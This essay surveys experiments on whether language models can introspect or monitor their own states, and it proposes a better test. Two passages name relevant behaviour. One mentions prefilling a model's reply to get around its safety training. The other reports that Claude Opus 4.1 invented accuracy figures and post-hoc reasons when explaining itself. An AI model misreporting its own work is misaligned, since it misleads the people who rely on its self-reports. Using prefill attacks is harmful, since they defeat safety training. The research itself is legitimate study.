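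The critique also covers *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). This study gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for instance by implying that the capital of France is Rome. It measured how strongly the true and false answers were present in the activations, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and had the model predict the level from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. Singh and colleagues got 50% and 55% from a classifier that was given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and so had no information about whether the prompt contained a conflict.

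Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by injecting a vector for the false answer, and the model's reports shifted in the expected direction. But a model that estimated the level from the names would also change its estimate if someone disturbed its representation of one of them.

The critique doesn't prove that the models were using only the text. A classifier can match a model's score in a different way, and an arbitrary direction may be hard to report because the activations hardly vary along it. Ji-An and colleagues also explicitly did not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. But the critique removes the reason to think that the models had privileged access, because the labels were too easy to predict without the models' weights. The text and the weights fully determine the activations, so a test of privileged access needs labels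 that an outsider without the weights cannot predict.

### A changed state or a changed prompt?

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text contains no clue about whether an injection occurred. Singh and colleagues object to how researchers interpret a correct report. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the second would have appeared to detect the first.

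They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" sushi, without directly altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced the original pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. On the same measure, Llama would count as substantially better at introspection than Claude. But both models often described the manipulated prompts as injections.

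Offering "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer did not solve the problem. Llama still performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the harder version of the test. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to any irregularity, and that these reports are not evidence of a special sensitivity to changes in their own states.

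The test is slightly odd because the manipulation was visible in the prompt, so a model could have recognised it by reading. A model that failed may have misunderstood the task or tended to choose one option. Success would not have been good evidence of introspection either, since a model could detect that something was unusual and then attribute it to an injection whenever the prompt looked normal.

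Knowing that one is in an unusual state is also different from knowing what caused it. A person who notices feeling anxious is introspecting, even if they can't tell whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. So the result mainly changes how to interpret a model's "yes". In these open models, it probably means that something is unusual, not that someone has altered the activations.

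Singh and colleagues could not run their version on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations, but another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant. Lindsey injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the Claude models succeeded at both tasks much more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could evidently distinguish an injected concept from the text they were reading, although that text was not designed to suggest a concept of its own.

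### "Did you mean to say that?"

Detecting irregularities does not explain another of Lindsey's experiments well. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having said it.

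Injecting a concept that matched the word, before the word appeared, made the model less suspicious. If the model were only detecting irregularities, the injection should have made it more suspicious. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the right one after the word had appeared, had no comparable effect. The model seems to compare what it apparently said with what it had been about to say, as recorded in its earlier activations.

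This experiment is the best evidence so far that a model consults its own internal states, partly because the question did not mention injections and the ability has an everyday use. Users sometimes write part of a model's response for it to get around its safety training, so developers train models to resist this. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple mechanism for checking consistency could produce the effect. The experiment also shows that introspection does not guarantee honest explanations, since the reasons the model invented had nothing to do with the real cause.

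### Can behaviour alone settle the question?

Singh and colleagues argue more broadly that good performance could not establish introspection in a strong sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate, and the state it describes would cause its reports, but few people would say that it was aware of its own states. Singh and colleagues hold that real introspection needs a representation that is about another representation, as when a person has the thought that they are thinking of bread. The threshold rule has no such representation, but it could print the same words as a system that does.

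An earlier version of the paper concluded that nobody could establish introspection "on behavioral grounds alone". The revised version calls for experiments in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, and ultimately for evidence about the mechanism as well. This more moderate position is easier to defend, because behavioural controls have already ruled out several simple explanations, including a general bias in Opus 4.1 towards answering "yes".

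The evidence about mechanisms is still incomplete. The circuit in Gemma is more complex than a single threshold, since many features feed into a common set of gates. But it could still be detecting only that activity is unusual, and nobody has found a representation in it that means "I am having a thought about bread". Such a representation is one of Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness, and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of one.

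### What should count as introspection?

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a less demanding definition of introspection, which they call "lightweight". A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Their definition requires neither consciousness nor a special inner sense.

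The paper's example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A high temperature produces more surprising text. The model wrote a short passage and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. It could recognise a low setting, and sometimes a high one if it was prompted to write more text first. The setting affected the judgement through the style of the text, so a correct judgement satisfies the definition.

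This definition seems too generous, because anyone could read the passage and make the same guess. Lindsey prefers a stricter definition from Song and colleagues, which requires introspection to give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computing. A model that correctly reports an injected concept meets this requirement if the outsider can see only the conversation.

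In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the lightweight definition leaves out what makes introspection special, and raises three objections to attributing it to language models.

The first is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who persists throughout. Different computers may handle different turns of a conversation, and according to Zakharova, only the text connects them, which the software resends each time. The "I" in a chatbot's answers is then like the narrator of a fictional diary, who describes an inner life that nobody has.

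This objection is the weakest. Zakharova acknowledges that some people would accept a subject that exists only for a moment. A person with severe amnesia can also report being hungry, so it isn't clear that reporting a current state requires much continuity. Text is also not always the only connection. In the experiment with the word "bread", the model's answer depended on earlier activations that had left no trace in the text, though without an injection the software could have recomputed those activations from the text.

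Another objection is that introspection, according to many philosophers, leaves no doubt about whose state is being observed. A person who feels hungry may be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but cannot sensibly wonder, in a phrase Zakharova takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" In the temperature test, the model's judgment leaves open whose temperature it is, because the model would judge another model's passage in the same way.

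This is a convincing criticism of the temperature test, but it does not apply to concept injection, where the model has no public text from which to infer the state. Zakharova does not discuss concept injection, but does describe the philosopher Gareth Evans's view that if someone seemed to remember an event from another person's life, this would not be faulty memory, because it would not be memory at all. The information would have arrived by an abnormal route. The same reasoning could answer the objection that a model can mistake someone else's word for its own after an injection, since an injected concept also arrives by an abnormal route.

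The third and most serious objection is that monitoring one's own states and using the results can't be enough for introspection, because a smart heating system would then qualify. It measures the temperature in each room, adjusts it and sends reports to the owner's phone. Defenders of the lightweight approach can reply that room temperatures are not mental states. Zakharova answers that the monitoring process could be the same for both, so the definition doesn't identify anything special about introspection. This is similar to the worry Singh and colleagues raise with the threshold rule.

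Introspection can be treated as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of state a system can report. A heating system reports a few quantities through sensors installed for that purpose, whereas a person can report moods, intentions and half-remembered names. In these experiments, language models could sometimes report a planted concept, the location of a disturbance, or whether a word matched what they had been about to produce. This range is wider than a heating system's but much narrower than a person's. Lindsey suggests trying the same method on whole statements, preferences and behavioural tendencies, which would show how much further the range extends.

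## How can a test tell self-monitoring from an imitation of it?

A model can score well on most tests of self-monitoring by some easier method than monitoring itself. People take similar shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* cites an experiment in which people felt more confident of remembering words printed in a large font than words in a small one. They based their confidence on the print, which anyone could see, rather than on their own memory.

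### The shortcuts and how to block them

Five shortcuts explain most of the good scores that have nothing to do with self-monitoring.

| Shortcut | How it produces a good score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised self-descriptions | The model repeats what its training text says about language models | Score what the model does, or ask about facts that did not exist during training |
| Surface cues of difficulty | The topic, wording or length of a question shows that it is hard | Compare the model with an outsider who sees the same question |
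| General knowledge about models | The model predicts what any similar model would do | Give a second model the same evidence and have it predict the first |
| Inference from its own output | The model rereads its answer and notices that it looks weak | Ask before the model writes anything, or in a separate conversation |
| Training on the test format | The model has practised on similar tests | Use unfamiliar tasks and arbitrary responses |

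*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what models say about themselves is generic. One of its controls is to ask a model the same questions about a generic subject, such as a typical assistant. If those answers predict the model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself do, its answers about itself contain no self-knowledge.

Another way to rule out memorised descriptions is to give the model a trait that no text describes. In an experiment recounted by Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and others trained GPT-4o to choose between products, such as condos, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about each feature, and the training examples showed only the choices. When they then asked GPT-4o how heavily it had weighed each feature, its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Without this training, the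 correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about the products does not explain the result. But the model might have stored each person's tastes as facts during training and later recalled them without observing any of its decisions.

To remove cues of difficulty, an experimenter can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the activations did little to improve predictions of which questions the model would get right if those predictions already accounted for difficulty. They could still help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

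Some models could recognise their own temperature setting from a passage they had written, but they probably did so using general knowledge about models. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models were no better at judging the temperature setting behind their own passages than other models were.

Training a model for a test can greatly raise its score. Singh and colleagues cite a model that, after training for the task, detected 95.5% of injected concepts with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.1 detected about 20% without such training.

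### Two games from animal research

Animals cannot describe their confidence, so psychologists let them act on it. Some experiments let an animal decline a difficult trial. Others test whether it can forecast its own behaviour by letting it choose a tool or hide food for a future need. Ackerman (2025) adapted these ideas into two games for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

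The Delegate Game works as follows:

1. The model takes a baseline test, which shows which questions it can answer.
2. It then sees 50 other questions, with marks for a simulated teammate's answers.
3. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

Ackerman tested 17 models released by six companies between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode, and Grok 3. The tests used 447 questions on graduate-level science and 500 on obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

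Ackerman mainly measured how closely a model's decisions followed its baseline results after removing what visible cues could predict. These cues included the question's topic and length, and experts' difficulty ratings where the dataset had them. For models that reveal token probabilities, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed some ability after these controls, but it was weak. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, so baseline correctness explained about 9% of the variation that the cues did not explain. Few models did better than chance on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

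Whether an answer was right only roughly indicates how sure the model was, so Ackerman also used the spread of the model's token probabilities in the baseline test. The best correlation on that measure was nearly 0.5. The models often relied at least as much on visible cues, and sometimes used them badly. For example, several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

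Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. In most cases the team did substantially worse than its better member. Some models tended not to delegate even to a teammate who had got everything right, and OpenAI's models were nearly always biased towards answering. A low score can therefore come from a trained habit as well as from poor monitoring.

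Claude Opus 4.1's explanations are a good reason to score a model's decisions instead of its words. It sometimes volunteered reasons for its choices, and claimed in one reply to have got 22% of the practice questions right and in another 64%, figures it had apparently made up. The game also did better than Ackerman's direct questions about confidence, because the models' decisions depended less on visible cues than their confidence ratings did.

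A model choosing between four lettered answers and "delegate" might delegate just because no letter had a high probability, which would require no assessment of its own knowledge. In a version where the model first decided only whether to answer or delegate, the effect was smaller but generally remained.

### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the baseline test again. It is told that its earlier answer, which it cannot see, was wrong, and is asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it.

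Some answers change whenever the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman therefore also used a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. If $c_{\text{game}}$ and $c_{\text{neutral}}$ are the shares of answers that change under the two prompts, the score is

$$\frac{c_{\text{game}}-c_{\text{neutral}}}{1-c_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.375. One that always avoids its earlier answer scores 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

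A model could also raise its score by guessing, by choosing an implausible option, or by answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for these strategies in models whose token probabilities were available or could be estimated by repeated sampling. A model that guessed would be right no more often than chance on questions it had first got wrong. A model that chose implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and one that answered more erratically would spread its probabilities more widely. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their scores on both sets of multiple-choice questions in ways that none of these strategies could explain.

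However, the models changed their answers more when they had been uncertain in the baseline test. A model that can predict its own answers should find the confident ones easiest to avoid.

The checks also don't rule out that a model takes the word "wrong" as a hint that the obvious answer is a trap and chooses the next most tempting one. Another model could do that equally well. A useful control would give both prompts to a second model and count how often it avoids the first model's original answer. Only the first model's advantage over the second would count as evidence that the first model had predicted its own answer.

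### How much credit belongs to self-monitoring?

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its teammate is right 60% of the time on any question, and the model must delegate exactly 40. The teammate will get 24 of those right on average, so the team's score depends only on how many right answers the model gives away:

$$\text{expected score}=(60-r)+0.6\times 40=84-r,$$

where $r$ is the number of delegated questions that the model would have answered correctly.

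| Who chooses the 40 questions | Wrong answers passed on | Right answers passed on | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| An outsider, by visible difficulty | 28 | 12 | 72 |
| The model | 30 | 10 | 74 |
| A perfect judge of the model | 40 | 0 | 84 |

The model scores 14 points above chance, but an outsider who has never seen its answers could get 12 of those points by skipping the questions that look hard. Only the other two points are evidence of self-monitoring. A meta-d′ ratio would not separate self-monitoring from judging how hard a question looks.

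A two-point gap is also hard to detect. Suppose that, in every 100 questions, the outsider gives away six right answers that the model keeps, and the model gives away four that the outsider keeps. On a 100-question test, this difference of two has a standard deviation of about three, so it could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions, the expected difference is 40 and the standard deviation is about 14, so an ordinary significance test would detect the gap about four times in five.

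The two-point gap also depends on who the outsider is. Someone who had studied the model's past answers might know that it is weak on chess or medieval history, and could close the gap.

### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model, the outsider, to predict the first one's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. A typical question gave the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second letter of the word the first model would write next. Each model had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

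After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. General ability doesn't explain the result, since each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The model was therefore doing more than repeating memorised facts about itself.

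The ability was narrow. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% against 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model starts to compute its answer internally and then reads off the letter. That would explain why the model fails on long outputs. This would be privileged access, but as Singh and colleagues point out, it need not involve monitoring, because a model can produce an answer silently without assessing whether the answer is any good.

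Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model may predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, or which of two words better continued a text. They then compared these answers with the probabilities that each model assigned to the sentences or words themselves.

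Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model had access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them more closely than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage, even on strings of random words, where no correct answer could make the two models agree.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. The comparison with a twin is also very strict. A tie means that a model's answers reveal nothing specific to it, but the model may still be using its own internal states, because its twin's may be nearly the same. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than others do and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts,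 but does not think it shows that models are aware of how they process information.

More recent results are just as mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how their answers would change in altered situations, and each predicted the other as well as itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations from other model families. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports that models explain themselves better than other models do, even more capable ones. Singh and colleagues reply that a model can read its own activations directly, while another model must first learn to translate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks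 but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Choosing a fair outsider

The most relevant prediction for self-monitoring is whether the model's answer will be right. Another model may predict this better because it is better at answering the questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen more often had the right answer. Llama might still have had some information about its own correctness that Qwen lacked. A fairer test checks whether adding a model's own judgement to the other model's improves the prediction.

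An outsider can also succeed because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations as it read each question and trained classifiers on them to predict whether it would answer correctly. They then tried to make the same prediction from another model's activations. Across all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over those of the best outsider. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, which could hide an advantage.

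When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, classifiers predicted a model's success on factual questions about 5% better from its own activations than from the other model's. A model's own activations still gave no advantage in mathematics. This would make sense if models memorise different facts, while any capable reader can see that a mathematics problem is hard. A test of self-monitoring therefore needs many questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The classifiers show that a model's activations contain private information about its success, but they don't show that the model uses it.

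### Does the internal signal drive the decision?

A model that beats the outsider may have noticed a visible cue that the outsider missed. Researchers can look for the source of the advantage by changing the model's activations and checking whether its decisions change accordingly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a model's reports don't depend on the state they are supposed to describe. The paper says its results leave open whether the model has privileged access, and that testing for it would require training a different model to predict the first one's responses.

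Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined an opt-out test with an intervention. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then saw them again with an option to abstain. The token probabilities from its first round of answers predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The other predictors included GPT-4o's success rate on each question across 20 runs with the options in different orders, so a general sense that the question was hard is unlikely to explain the result.

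The intervention used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations outsiders can access. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the resulting vector as the model answered new questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it.

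This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence. Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their vector may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the abstain option, which would make the result nearly circular. They estimate that two-thirds of the effect came from a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift also includes the probability of abstaining.

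The signal also predicted errors poorly. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, it got 59% of those right, and when it answered 93% of them, it got 54% right. The intervention mostly changed how often Gemma answered and had little effect on how well it chose which questions to answer.

### A combined test

A better experiment would take the signal from a stage at which the model could not abstain, and would include an outsider. It needs a model with open weights, or the developer's cooperation. It could run as follows:

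1. After the developers have fixed the weights, a program generates 2,000 problems in invented subjects, such as the grammar of a made-up language. Testers add 2,000 new factual questions and 2,000 new mathematics problems.
2. The model answers every question, with no option to delegate.
3. In a new conversation for each question, the model replies with one of two arbitrary words, one meaning "keep" and the other "delegate". The words swap meanings halfway through. Within each subject, testers delegate the 40% of questions for which the model gave "delegate" the highest probability, so a general reluctance to delegate cannot lower its score.
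4. Two other models of similar ability learn from several thousand of the model's marked answers to other questions, including some in the invented subjects. Testers combine their predictions with visible cues into a single outsider, which also chooses 40% of the questions.
5. Testers find a direction in the activations that separates right from wrong answers in a separate set of questions from the second step. They then pair test questions that the outsider considers equally risky but that the model answered differently, one right and one wrong. They copy the signal along that direction from one question to the other just before the model decides. As a control, they copy an equally large signal along an unrelated direction.

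The fifth step is the most important. The outsider cannot tell the paired questions apart. If the copied signal changes the model's decision and the control does not, the model is therefore acting on something the outsider lacks. Testers should also check that copying the signal does not simply change the model's answer.

Testers should publish the criteria beforehand. A reasonable criterion is that the model must beat the outsider by a statistically significant margin in each subject, with the teammate's accuracy fixed at 60%, as in the example above.

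| Result | What it would justify saying |
|---|---|
| The model beats chance but not the outsider | Its decisions are useful for sorting questions, but are no evidence of self-monitoring |
| It beats the outsider, but the copied signal has no effect | It has an advantage of unknown origin, possibly a cue that the outsider missed |
| The copied signal moves its decisions, but it does not beat the outsider | It acts on an internal signal that is no better than an outsider's guess |
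| It beats the outsider and the signal moves its decisions, but only in familiar subjects | It monitors itself in those subjects, perhaps because it has practised on similar questions |
| It does both in the invented subjects too | It has a capacity for self-monitoring that extends to new tasks |
| It does not beat the outsider, but a classifier trained on its activations does | It contains useful information about its errors that it does not use |

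The last result would be the most useful to developers, because training might teach the model to use the information. The fifth result would be the best evidence of metacognition, because the model would be assessing its own work and acting on the assessment.

It would still fall short of introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense, which requires a representation about the model's own state. They suggest checking whether the same signal also affects other behaviour, such as hedging. Testers could replace the teammate with a paid hint or a second attempt and copy the signal again. If the signal changed the decision to delegate but not the decision to buy a hint, it would probably be specific to delegating rather than a general estimate of whether the answer is right.
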